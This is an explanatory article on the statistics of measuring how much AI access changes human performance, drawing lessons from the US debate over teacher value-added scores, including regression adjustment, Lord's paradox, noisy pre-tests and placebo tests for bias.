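# Measuring what an AI system adds to human performance: lessons from teacher value-added

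## What uplift studies and value-added scores try to measure

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance, such as how quickly programmers finish a task or whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure. A value-added score estimates how much a particular teacher changes pupils' test scores, after adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics. American researchers have argued over value-added scores since the 1990s, while uplift studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, began only a few years ago.

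Uplift studies and value-added scores both depend on an outcome that nobody can observe. A pupil can't spend the same year with two different teachers, and a programmer can't do the same task for the first time both with AI and without it. Researchers have to infer the missing outcome from a comparison, and much of the trouble with both measures comes from choosing what to compare.

### Potential outcomes and average effects

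Statisticians write the effect of an AI system on a person as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's result on a task with the system and Y(0) is the result the same person would have had on the same task, at the same time, without it. If a paralegal would need 50 minutes to draft a contract with the system and 60 minutes without it, the effect is −10 minutes. When the paralegal gets the system, the employer can record the 50 minutes but not the 60, which is the counterfactual. Rubin, Stuart and Zanutto (2003) applied this notation to schools and teachers in *A Potential Outcomes View of Value-Added Assessment in Education*. They treat causal inference as a missing-data problem in which at least half of the data are always missing.

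Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers settle for the average effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a group. This equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), and the two means can come from different people, provided the people are alike. Often they are not. If a firm compares employees who chose to use AI with employees who did not, the difference between their average results has two parts:

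$$\bar{Y}_{\text{users}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{non-users}} = \text{effect on users} + \left[\bar{Y}(0)_{\text{users}} - \bar{Y}(0)_{\text{non-users}}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if neither had access to AI. Random assignment, such as deciding who gets access by coin toss, makes this gap zero on average, because the toss is unrelated to anyone's skill or keenness.

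Random assignment balances the groups on average, but in any single trial luck can still put the better people in one group, so researchers report a confidence interval around the estimated effect. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Researchers often state effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. An estimate of 0.3 standard deviations with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7 is compatible with either a large benefit or slight harm.

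Rubin and colleagues point out that a pupil's gain over a year equals the teacher's effect only if the pupil would otherwise have stayed at the same level, and children learn and forget things without formal instruction. They illustrate the problem with a puzzle that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1967. A university wants to know whether its food affects men's and women's weight differently. Average weight is the same in June as in September for both sexes. One statistician compares the average gains, finds zero for both, and concludes that there is no difference. A second compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds that the men weigh more in June, and concludes that the food increases men's weight more. Every student ate the university's food, so the data contain no Y(0), which here is a student's weight on some other diet. Either statistician can be right,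 depending on what those weights would have been. A before-and-after study of people who take up AI, with no comparison group, also has to assume how they would have performed without it.

### Uplift studies and who runs them

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "human uplift study" for randomised trials of AI's effect on human performance, and for quasi-experiments, which rely on a change outside the participants' control instead of random assignment. The usual design compares two groups, or arms. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), one arm could use the internet and the other could use the internet plus the leading models from three AI companies.

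The alternative in an uplift study can be an older AI model rather than no AI. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model adds to what people can do on their own.

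Organisations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Paskov et al., 2026) compares four of them. RAND, an American research institute, has counted any increase in human performance from AI access. The British government's AI safety institute has meant the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and Anthropic's usage is close to that. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, with no human involved. The paper also calls the word a misnomer, since some of these studies find that AI access makes people no better or even worse. The standard example is METR's first trial with software developers, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% in early 2025 (Becker, Rush et al., 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity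 Experiment Design*). The most useful definition of uplift is the change, positive or negative, that access to an AI system causes in human performance, relative to a stated alternative.

Developers of the most capable models want this number for safety reasons as well as commercial ones. Benchmarks mostly compare AI systems with each other, so they don't show whether a person planning an attack would get any further with a model than with a search engine, which is what a safety team needs to know. Anthropic listed two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario, among its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Judgements about such risks affect what the public can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, the company released that model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the general-use version that block certain tasks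 in biology and cybersecurity. A similar question arises about AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of this work never becomes public, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed the people who do it. They approached 53 practitioners and spoke to 16 of them in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and only one at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Nine had been published, four were under review, and three will probably stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons. Six studies were about biology, the most common subject,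 and seven concerned worst-case misuse in some way.

Sample sizes ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, which is small. If researchers split 110 people into two equal groups and simply compare the group averages, the 95% interval extends about 0.37 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. They usually couldn't distinguish a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations from zero, even though an effect that size would lift an average participant above 58% of the control group. A good pre-test, or several tasks per person, narrows the interval. The interviews probably give a better picture of academic and nonprofit work than of companies' in-house work, and they predate the models of 2026.

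### Value-added scores and the fight over them

The term "value added" comes from the economics of production, where it means the value a product gains at each stage of manufacture. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, describe the analogous idea for schools, which is to estimate how much this year's teacher added to what a pupil had learned by the end of last year. A statistical model predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and other characteristics, and the teacher is credited with the average amount by which the class scores above or below the prediction. In the notation of potential outcomes, a pupil has one possible result for every teacher he or she might have had. The value-added score is meant to estimate how much better or worse comparable pupils would do, on average, with one teacher than with a typical teacher.

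William Sanders, a statistician in Tennessee, brought the method into policy. According to The Knoxville Focus, he adapted an approach from an animal breeder, and state lawmakers adopted the resulting system in 1992. For years few other states followed. Rotherham (2010) counted only four states that required test scores to be the main basis of a teacher's evaluation, and five that banned their use in evaluations. Then in 2009 the federal government set up Race to the Top, a competition among states for $4.35 billion of school-reform money that gave the most weight to plans for evaluating teachers and principals. Within about a year, twelve states had passed new laws on evaluation and all the bans were gone. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023) reports that more than 40 states had such policies by 2013. In 2015, the federal government dropped teacher evaluation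 as a condition of funding.

The dispute became public in August 2010, when the *Los Angeles Times* published scores for about 6,000 named elementary school teachers. According to the National Education Policy Center (2018), the newspaper sorted them into five levels, from least to most effective, and the teachers' union called the decision to publish "the height of journalistic irresponsibility." PBS NewsHour's *A Brief Overview of Teacher Evaluation Controversies* (2013) lists the events that followed. A fifth-grade teacher died by suicide the next month, and the family blamed the published ratings. In 2012 the *New York Post* named the city's "worst teacher." That September, 26,000 Chicago teachers went on strike for seven days, partly over a rule that would base 40% of a teacher's evaluation on pupils' growth, often measured by tests. Florida's teachers' union went to court.

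The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warned that the models typically measure correlation and that the scores have large standard errors, so they can vary widely by chance. In November 2015, the American Educational Research Association cautioned against high-stakes use of the scores (AERA, 2015). However, a three-year study of 3,000 teachers for the Gates Foundation concluded, according to PBS NewsHour, that the scores accurately reflected teachers' impact. It still recommended that they form only a third to a half of an evaluation.

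According to the American Statistical Association, most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to differences among teachers. At 1%, the standard deviation of teacher effects is a tenth of the standard deviation of pupils' scores; at 14%, it is a bit more than a third. The average score of a class of 25 has a chance error of about a fifth of a pupil standard deviation, though adjusting for earlier scores reduces it. The differences that administrators want to detect can therefore be about as large as the noise, which helps to explain why people could look at the same scores and disagree. Those differences may still matter a great deal to a child who has a series of good or bad teachers.

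### Four difficulties

Koedel and colleagues name bias and instability as the critics' two main complaints. These can usefully be divided further. Suppose a running club wants to know whether its coach makes people faster.

Assignment is nonrandom when pupils get a particular teacher, or people use a particular AI tool, for reasons related to how well they would have done anyway. For example, the keenest runners in a club may ask for a certain coach, but they would also improve with another one.

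Baseline differences are gaps in performance that exist before the treatment begins. If we compare only final results, we mistake these gaps for an effect of the treatment. For example, the coach's group was already two minutes faster over five kilometres in January. Timing everyone in January lets us account for that head start, but it doesn't measure how keen the runners are.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. Most runners who hire the coach after their worst race would do better next time even without the coach.

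An estimate is unstable if it changes from year to year, or from one reasonable method to another, even though the thing it estimates may not have changed. When a group has only eight runners, two head colds can turn a good season into a bad one. Teachers' scores change a lot. The Economic Policy Institute cites a finding from five large urban districts that fewer than a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were there the next, and another third had fallen into the bottom two fifths.

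### How far the analogy goes

Uplift studies and value-added scores are most alike in what they have to assume. Both must specify an alternative for comparison. Rubin and colleagues ask whether a school's results should be compared with those of another particular school, an average of schools, or no school, and expect a different answer in each case. Someone interviewed by Paskov and colleagues makes the same point about coding assistants, which programmers adopted when they already had autocomplete. The measured uplift depends partly on what the control group is allowed to use.

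Both also assume that one person's result does not depend on what other people receive. But classmates affect each other, participants in an AI trial swap tips, and members of the control group may use a chatbot without telling the researchers. Both assume that the treatment stays the same, but teachers have good and bad years, and AI companies change their products without notice. The changes were at least known in the biology trial, where participants in the AI arm received a new model on day 28 and another on day 35.

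The designs are much less alike. A school district computes value-added scores for hundreds or thousands of teachers at once, from administrative records it already keeps, to rank them. Luck partly determines who ranks at the top and bottom. Most uplift studies test one or a few systems on people the researchers recruited, and the researchers can randomly assign who uses the AI. Experiments that randomly assign classes to teachers are rare and depend on principals agreeing to them. Much of the statistical method in the value-added literature compensates for the lack of random assignment, so a well-run AI trial can do without it. It becomes relevant again whenever the evidence on AI comes from people who chose for themselves whether to use it.

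Uplift studies and value-added scores also differ in their zero point. Every pupil has some teacher, so value-added scores measure distance from the average teacher, whose score is zero by construction. If every teacher in a state became twice as good overnight, the scores would not show the improvement. People can work without AI, so uplift studies can use unaided work as their zero, but this baseline is becoming harder to obtain. Becker and colleagues started a second trial with developers in August 2025 and came to regard its data as unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR's pilot of November 2026 gave every participant a model. A study like that compares one source of help with another, much as a value-added score compares one teacher with the rest.

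## How value-added models adjust for baseline differences

A value-added score depends on a prediction of how each pupil would have scored with a typical teacher. The prediction is based mainly on the pupil's earlier scores, because a class that starts the year well ahead will probably finish ahead, whoever teaches it.

### The calculation

A common version has two steps. In the first, an analyst takes all the pupils in the district and fits a regression, which finds the weights that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones:

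$$Y_{ijt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 X_{it} + \beta_3 S_{it} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

- $Y_{ijt}$ is the test score of pupil $i$, taught by teacher $j$, in year $t$.
- $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same pupil's score a year earlier, which serves as the pre-test.
- $X_{it}$ stands for the pupil's characteristics, such as family poverty, first language and special-education status.
- $S_{it}$ stands for characteristics of the class or school, such as the average earlier score of the pupil's classmates.
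- $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the weights. For example, $\beta_1 = 0.7$ means that pupils who were one point ahead last year tend to be 0.7 points ahead this year.
- $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the residual, the part of the score that the prediction misses.

In the second step, the analyst averages the residuals of each teacher's pupils:

$$\hat{\mu}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \text{ taught by } j} \hat{\varepsilon}_{ijt}$$

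Here $n_j$ is the number of pupils teacher $j$ has, $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the teacher's value-added score, and the hats mark estimates. Suppose the prediction is simply 20 points plus 0.7 times last year's score, and a teacher has four pupils:

| Last year's score | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| 50 | 55 | 54 | −1 |
| 60 | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| 80 | 76 | 78 | +2 |

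The residuals average +2, so the teacher's value-added score is 2 points. The fourth pupil raises it despite scoring lower than last year, because pupils who start at 80 usually fall further.

The average residual contains more than the teacher's effect. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) splits the residual into the teacher's effect, a shock that hits the whole class, and each pupil's luck. Pupils' luck tends to cancel out in a large class, but a class shock, such as building work on test day, does not. Chetty and his colleagues therefore predict a teacher's effect in one year from the average residuals of the teacher's classes in other years. Many analysts also apply shrinkage, which pulls noisy scores towards the average.

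The two-step method can adjust too much. If the best teachers tend to get the pupils with the highest earlier scores, the first regression attributes some of the teachers' success to those scores, and the second step cannot recover it. One alternative is to estimate the teacher effects and the weights together in a single regression, but Koedel and colleagues note that this can adjust too little. The choice seems to matter little for most teachers, since the two methods' teacher scores had a correlation of 0.98 in the data that Chetty and colleagues used.

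According to Koedel and colleagues, earlier test scores are by far the most important control variables, and once a model includes several of them, adding demographic characteristics changes little overall. Even a good set of controls may not remove the bias from nonrandom assignment of students to teachers, so this has to be tested empirically.

### Gain scores and lagged scores

The equation above is a lagged-score model, because last year's score appears among the predictors. The main alternative, the gain-score model, fixes $\beta_1$ at 1. Last year's score can then move to the left-hand side, and the model predicts each pupil's gain:

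$$Y_{ijt} - Y_{i,t-1} = \beta_0 + \beta_2 X_{it} + \beta_3 S_{it} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The gain-score model assumes that earlier learning persists in full. If one pupil starts the year ten points ahead of another, and they have equally good teachers and the same characteristics, the model predicts that the first pupil will finish ten points ahead. The lagged-score model estimates from the data how much of the lead usually remains, but it still assumes that the same fraction remains for every pupil, whatever their starting score.

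In practice the estimated fraction is well below 1. Koedel and colleagues give a typical range of 0.6 to 0.8. Rothstein (2009), in *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation*, got 0.68 for the reading scores of about 49,000 fifth-graders in North Carolina. This fraction was low partly because the fourth-grade test was noisy and partly because fifth-grade scores were less spread out, so it doesn't mean that the children forgot a third of what they knew. After correcting for noise in the tests, Rothstein estimated a correlation of 0.96 between a pupil's true achievement in fourth and fifth grade, which means the order of the pupils hardly changed.

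Whatever its cause, the low slope biases the gain-score model. In Rothstein's data, fourth-grade scores and fifth-grade gains had a correlation of −0.52, so a teacher with a high-scoring class could expect small gains. Rothstein compared several models with a fuller one that also used earlier scores in reading and maths, family background, and hours of television. If principals assigned pupils to classes using only the information in the fuller model, the variance of the bias in the gain-score model was 53% of the variance of teachers' true effects. With last year's reading score as a predictor it was 13%, and with two more reading scores from third grade it was 3%. For a ranking by raw final scores, it was 318%. Principals surely know things that are not in the fuller model, so these figures are better for comparing models than for judging how much bias remains. Koedel and colleagues find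 that other studies also support the lagged-score model, which most districts and researchers now use.

### Lord's paradox

When two classes start at different levels, the two models can rank their teachers in opposite orders from the same data. Suppose Ms Adams's class goes from an average of 60 to 65, and Mr Brown's goes from 40 to 47. Brown's pupils gained 7 points and Adams's gained 5, so the gain-score model puts Brown ahead by 2 points. If the slope $\beta_1$ is 0.7, the lagged-score model predicts that the initial 20-point gap will shrink to 14. The actual gap at the end of the year is 18, so this model puts Adams ahead by 4 points.

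The disagreement follows from a simple identity:

$$\text{lagged-score difference} = \text{gain-score difference} + (1 - \beta_1) \times \text{starting gap}$$

Here that gives −2 + 0.3 × 20 = 4. The models agree only if the slope is 1 or the groups start level.

This is Lord's paradox, originally a puzzle about university food and students' weight. Tu and Hodges (2025), in *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models*, simulated data for 100 women and 100 men to illustrate it. The women's average weight went from 56.2 to 55.75 kg and the men's from 70.9 to 70.08 kg. The men therefore lost 0.37 kg more on average than the women, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the slope of final weight on initial weight was 0.77, and after adjusting for initial weight, the men's final weight was 3.02 kg higher than the women's.

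To decide between Adams and Brown, we need to know what would have happened to the gap if both classes had had equally good teachers. Brown did better if the gap would have stayed at 20 points, and Adams did better if it would have shrunk to 14. We can't tell which from the test scores alone. Eriksson and Häggström (2014) show in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* that two different processes can generate equivalent data. In one, nobody's ability changes and all the movement in the scores is noise, so the comparison of gains is right. In the other, the tests are perfect and ability changes, so the adjusted comparison is right. To choose between them, we need outside knowledge, such as how noisy the test is and whether able children plausibly lose ability between two tests.

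### Why a noisy pre-test adjusts too little

Suppose two groups have average true abilities of 60 and 50. The stronger group gets a treatment that has no effect, and nobody learns or forgets anything between the pre-test and the final test. Within each group, the pre-test has a reliability of 0.8, so 80% of the variation in scores reflects ability and 20% is luck.

A pupil who scores 10 points above the group's average on the pre-test was probably both somewhat better than average and somewhat lucky. The luck doesn't carry over, so on the final test such pupils are only 8 points above average, and the regression slope is 0.8. If the two groups' averages differ by 10 points, the adjustment removes 0.8 × 10 = 8 points of that gap, and the remaining 2 points look like an effect of the treatment.

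It may help to picture two pupils, one from each group, who both scored 55 on the pre-test. The pupil from the stronger group scored below that group's average and was probably unlucky, so our best guess of his ability is 60 − 0.8 × 5 = 56. The pupil from the weaker group was probably lucky, and our best guess for her is 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54. The regression treats them as equals, but on the final test pupils like him will beat pupils like her by 2 points on average. As long as ability persists in full,

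$$\text{false effect} = (1 - \text{reliability}) \times \text{true gap}$$

Eriksson and Häggström derived the same result for a trait that varies continuously instead of dividing people into two groups. They also simulated 1,000 datasets in which no child's ability changed and half the variation in pre-test scores, at a given level of the trait, was noise. More than 98% of the datasets showed a positive effect of the trait on improvement. They suspected the same bias in a 2008 study of 105 first-graders, which had concluded that children who place numbers more evenly on a number line learn more from arithmetic training. Those children had already scored higher on a four-problem arithmetic pre-test. The reanalysis found that the bias could account for the whole effect.

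School tests are longer than that but still noisy. Rothstein put the reliability of North Carolina's fourth- and fifth-grade reading tests at 0.86, and of a shorter test at the start of third grade at 0.72. With a gap of 10 points, the false effects would be 1.4 and 2.8 points. They would probably be somewhat larger in practice, because a test is less reliable within a group of similar pupils than across a whole state. *Correcting for Test Score Measurement Error in ANCOVA Models* (Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) describes the noise in earlier scores as typically large, uneven across pupils, and regularly overlooked.

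The gain-score model gives the correct estimate in the example because neither group gains anything on average. It is biased when gaps would shrink without treatment. If the 10-point gap in ability would have narrowed to 8 anyway, the gain-score estimate of the useless treatment's effect on the stronger group would be −2 points. The lagged-score estimate, with the same noisy pre-test, would be 1.6 points too high.

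Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, argue that these opposite biases explain Lord's puzzle. They think both statisticians were trying to estimate the same effect with biased methods, whereas many earlier writers had concluded that the two were answering different questions. They simulated students whose sex had a direct effect of 6.0 kg on final weight. Comparing gains gave an estimate of 0.0 kg. Adjusting for a single noisy measurement of initial weight gave 7.8 kg, and adjusting for the average of two gave 7.0 kg. They advise against gain scores in most observational research. That seems too strong as a general rule, because their simulation favours adjustment by assuming that sex affects later weight directly, just as Eriksson and Häggström's favours gain scores by assuming that ability never changes. An analyst who doesn't know which assumptions hold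 should probably report both estimates.

Using more pre-tests reduces the false effect. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.89, which cuts the false effect in the example from 2 points to 1.1. An analyst who knows the reliability can also correct for it by dividing the estimated slope (0.8) by the reliability (also 0.8) to recover the true slope of 1.

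Correcting for noise in pupils' earlier test scores can introduce bias. Guarino, Ham and colleagues (2013), in *Sending Teacher Value-Added into Tailspin*, simulated cohorts of 320 pupils in classes of 20 and tried two established corrections. Both were largely unbiased when pupils were assigned to classes by true ability, but biased when they were assigned by observed test scores. In the extreme case where a principal uses only last year's score, pupils with the same score who end up in different classes differ only by chance. The ordinary adjustment for that score is then already right, and correcting for noise makes it too large.

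The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose the stronger group is programmers who chose to use an AI assistant, and the weaker group is colleagues who did not. If the assistant has no effect, it still appears to add 2 points after adjustment for a pre-test with a reliability of 0.8. If the weaker programmers use it instead, a useless assistant appears to lower scores by 2 points, and an assistant that really adds 2 points appears to have no effect. Companies often have worse pre-tests than schools, perhaps one manager's rating or a month's count of completed tasks. With a reliability of 0.5, the false effect would be 5 points. However, if the company gave licences strictly to those with the highest ratings, adjusting for the rating would work despite the noise, provided the regression line had the right shape.

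If users already had the assistant when the company gave the pre-test, their baseline includes part of the assistant's benefit, and adjusting for the baseline subtracts that part from the estimate.

### Ceilings, floors and unequal scales

Both models also assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. On a test with a maximum of 100, a pupil who starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however good the teaching. Because of this ceiling effect, a teacher with many such pupils will look worse than a colleague whose class starts at 60. In a floor effect, the test is so hard that most pupils get nothing right, and they may learn a good deal before their scores move at all. The lagged-score model works better here than the gain-score model because it can estimate from the data that high scorers gain less, but a straight line fits badly where scores bunch up against a limit.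 Noise also varies along the scale. In the state test data that Guarino and colleagues examined, scores were most precise a little below the middle of the range and much less precise at the extremes.

Even without a ceiling, equal gains in points may not be equal gains in learning. Going from 40 to 50 may take more or less learning than going from 70 to 80, and it isn't clear how one would find out. Rothstein doubts that a test scale can have equal steps both within a grade and from one grade to the next, and points out that value-added models are hard to justify without such a scale. The gain-score model subtracts last year's score from this year's, so both tests must share a scale. The lagged-score model doesn't need this, because its slope can convert one scale into the other.

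The choice of scale can greatly change an individual teacher's value-added ranking. Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, took 18 datasets of pupils' answers to individual questions and scored each in several standard ways, such as counting correct answers or giving some questions more weight. They kept the value-added model the same, and the different scores were highly correlated. Yet the rankings of teachers or schools varied by more than 20 percentile points on average, and over half of the teachers or schools landed in more than one quarter of the ranking, depending on the scoring method. The rankings were steadier in datasets where every pupil had answered every question.

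A ceiling on scores can distort studies that compare how much AI assistance helps different groups. Suppose graders mark reports out of 10. Novices score 4 alone and 7 with AI, while experts score 9 alone and 9.5 with AI. The experts could gain at most one point, however much their reports improved, so the scores don't establish that AI helps novices six times as much.

Time has no such ceiling, but the comparison depends on the units. If AI cuts a novice's task from 60 minutes to 30 and an expert's from 20 to 10, the novice saves three times as many minutes, but both save half their time. AI therefore narrows the gap between them in minutes but not in percentage terms. If a task is so hard that nobody finishes it with or without AI, a floor effect can hide any uplift.

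Some researchers divide each gain by the room for improvement, so that on a 100-point test, going from 50 to 75 and from 90 to 95 both count as one half. This makes noise in the pre-test a bigger problem. According to *Normal gains*, the version that allows for differences between individuals is biased downwards, and including the pre-test in the model does not fully remove the bias. It is usually better to choose tasks on which even the best participants have plenty of room to improve.

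### What a pre-test adds to a randomised trial

Since random assignment leaves no baseline gap on average, a simple comparison of final results is unbiased without any pre-test. The reason to give one anyway is precision. Much of the variation in final results comes from differences in skill that existed beforehand, and a pre-test lets the analyst take some of it out:

$$\text{residual variance} = (1 - r^2) \times \text{variance of the outcome}$$

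Here $r$ is the correlation between the pre-test and the outcome within each group. With a correlation of 0.8, about what Rothstein found between reading scores in adjacent grades, the residual variance falls to 36% of its original size and the confidence interval narrows to 60%. For the median uplift study, which has 110 people, the interval would shrink from 0.37 standard deviations on either side of the estimate to 0.22. Without a pre-test, researchers would need about 300 people to get an interval that narrow. Researchers running an AI trial may not find such a good pre-test, especially if the main task is unlike anything the participants have done before. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink only to 0.32.

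The analyst should enter the pre-test as a predictor instead of subtracting it from the final score. If both tests have the same variance, the variance of gains is 2(1 − r) times that of final scores, where r is the correlation between the tests. At a correlation of 0.8 this is 40%, slightly worse than the 36% that remains when the pre-test is used as a predictor. At a correlation of 0.3 it is 140%, so subtracting a weakly correlated pre-test is worse than ignoring it. *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* compares six methods that are all unbiased under proper randomisation, and finds that adjusting for the pre-test is one of the two most efficient.

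The pre-test also corrects for chance differences between randomly assigned groups. Suppose the AI group scores 3 points higher on a pre-test with a reliability of 0.8. Because chance formed the groups, the best guess is that 80% of the difference, or 2.4 points, reflects ability and the rest is luck on the test. If ability persists, the slope on the pre-test is 0.8, so the adjustment removes 2.4 points. Noise in the pre-test therefore leaves no false effect here, unlike in the earlier example. Ignoring the pre-test would overstate the AI's effect by 2.4 points, while comparing gains would subtract all 3 points and understate it by 0.6.

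Researchers should commit to the adjustment before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever analysis gives the answer they like. They should also give the pre-test before participants learn which group they are in, because those who have just found out they won't get the AI may not try very hard.

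## Testing for bias when students are not assigned at random

A value-added model treats pupils with the same earlier scores and recorded characteristics as interchangeable, but schools don't when they assign pupils to teachers. According to Rothstein, principals may group children by ability or deliberately mix them, send weak readers to the teacher who is best at teaching reading, and separate children who cause trouble together. Some may give easy classes to teachers they want to reward and difficult ones to teachers they hope will leave. Parents also lobby for a favourite teacher. Much of this depends on things that principals and parents know and the analyst doesn't. If the same teachers get the easier pupils every year, more years of data won't remove the bias.

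Researchers can't adjust for information they don't have, so they have looked for signs of the bias that missing information can cause. They have checked whether teachers appear to affect things they can't affect, whether scores change as predicted when teachers move, and whether the predictions still hold when pupils get their teachers by lottery.

### Teachers' apparent effects on the past

A fifth-grade teacher can't change what pupils learned in fourth grade. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), Jesse Rothstein based a placebo test on this, a check for an apparent effect where no real one is possible. He tested whether, in three widely used value-added models, a child's fifth-grade teacher helped predict the child's gains in fourth grade. In data from North Carolina, all three models failed by showing large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Fourth-grade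 gains varied nearly as much between fifth-grade classrooms as fifth-grade gains did.

So the schools were sorting pupils in a way that was related to their recent progress, and progress tends to reverse. A pupil whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average would, on average, have a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average. Suppose a teacher receives a class whose fourth-grade gains were half a standard deviation above average. The class's next gain will probably be 0.2 standard deviations below average, or about 0.11 on the scale of Rothstein's reading scores, even if the teaching is average. A table in Hanushek and Rivkin (2010) lists the standard deviation of teacher effects in North Carolina as 0.11 to 0.15. In a gain-score model, then, one such class could make an average teacher appear clearly worse than average.

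Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, agree that the test detects tracking, the sorting of pupils into classes by achievement, but deny that tracking must bias value-added scores. A score is unbiased if the assignment of pupils to this year's teacher is unrelated to any influence on this year's results that the controls miss. The placebo test concerns different influences, those on past results.

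A teacher can appear to affect her students' past gains even when the estimate of her effect is unbiased. Suppose a principal fills the fifth-grade classes strictly by fourth-grade scores. The teacher of the top class gets many children who have just had a good year, so she appears to affect their fourth-grade gains. But because only those scores determined the assignment, the ordinary adjustment for them is enough to make the estimate of her effect unbiased.

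One version of Rothstein's test allows for this by holding the fourth-grade score constant and checking whether the fifth-grade teacher predicts the third-grade score. Goldhaber and Chaplin show, with algebra and simulations, that a model can fail even this version when its value-added scores are unbiased. A model that passes may still be biased. They also point out that sorting in one grade is evidence about another only if schools sort students the same way in both. The published version of their paper, *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, reports large false effects of future teachers even when students are randomly assigned to classrooms.

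Small classes are one reason for false effects. *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) studied a value-added model that gives every pupil a personal rate of growth. If principals sort only on that permanent rate, a child's fifth-grade teacher should be equally informative about the child's third-grade and fourth-grade gains. Rothstein tested this school by school, using only children who had stayed in the same school for several years. That left so few pupils per teacher that one teacher's pupils will have had a better fourth-grade year than another's by luck alone, and a test designed for very large samples can then falsely indicate sorting.

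Kinsler proposed a different test, which fits the model with and without the future teachers and checks whether including them improves the fit by more than chance would. On the same North Carolina pupils, the new test still found sorting when the model assumed that a teacher's effect never fades. When Kinsler let the effect fade at a more realistic rate, the new test no longer found sorting. Rothstein's test still did, so both changes were needed to reverse the result. Kinsler's simulations suggest that none of these tests works well when the model is wrong about how learning accumulates.

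North Carolina's principals may still have assigned children non-randomly, because a test can miss sorting when there is too little data. But a failed placebo test is not enough to reject a value-added model, since it doesn't estimate the size of the bias.

### Teachers' apparent effects on height

In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) fitted ordinary value-added models to the heights of pupils in New York City, which no teacher could plausibly affect. The standard deviation of teachers' "effects" on height was nearly as large as that of their effects on maths and reading.

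Most of this spread turned out to be noise rather than sorting. By a rough calculation, the average score of a class of 25 has a chance error of 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for last year's scores reduces this to 0.12 if they have a correlation of 0.8 with this year's. So even if teachers had no effect, their raw value-added scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.12, about the same as that of the real differences between teachers in North Carolina.

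Bitler and colleagues found no sign that schools sorted pupils by their previous height, though they could not rule out sorting on something unobserved. Their result is mainly a reason not to treat the spread of raw scores as evidence that teachers differ. Averaging over several years or shrinking estimates towards the mean reduces noise, but neither removes the bias that arises when a teacher gets the same kind of pupils every year, the problem Rothstein raised.

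### Predicting what happens when a teacher moves

To measure bias, and not merely detect it, we need to know how large a difference the scores predict and how much of it materialises. Chetty and colleagues define a forecast coefficient, written λ. Take two teachers whose value-added scores, calculated from other years' classes, differ by one point, and assign pupils to them at random. The forecast coefficient is the average difference in the pupils' results that follows. Forecast bias is the part of the predicted difference that fails to appear:

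$$B = 1 - \lambda$$

If the scores predict a difference of 10 points and only 8 appear, λ is 0.8 and the forecast bias is 20%.

Checking that teachers with good records go on getting good results isn't enough to rule out bias, because a teacher who always receives children with unmeasured advantages will have good results every year. In the New York City data that Chetty and colleagues used, pupils' adjusted results rose by 0.998 points for each point of predicted value-added. This slope would be close to 1 even if the scores were badly biased, because the researchers chose the prediction formula to make it 1.

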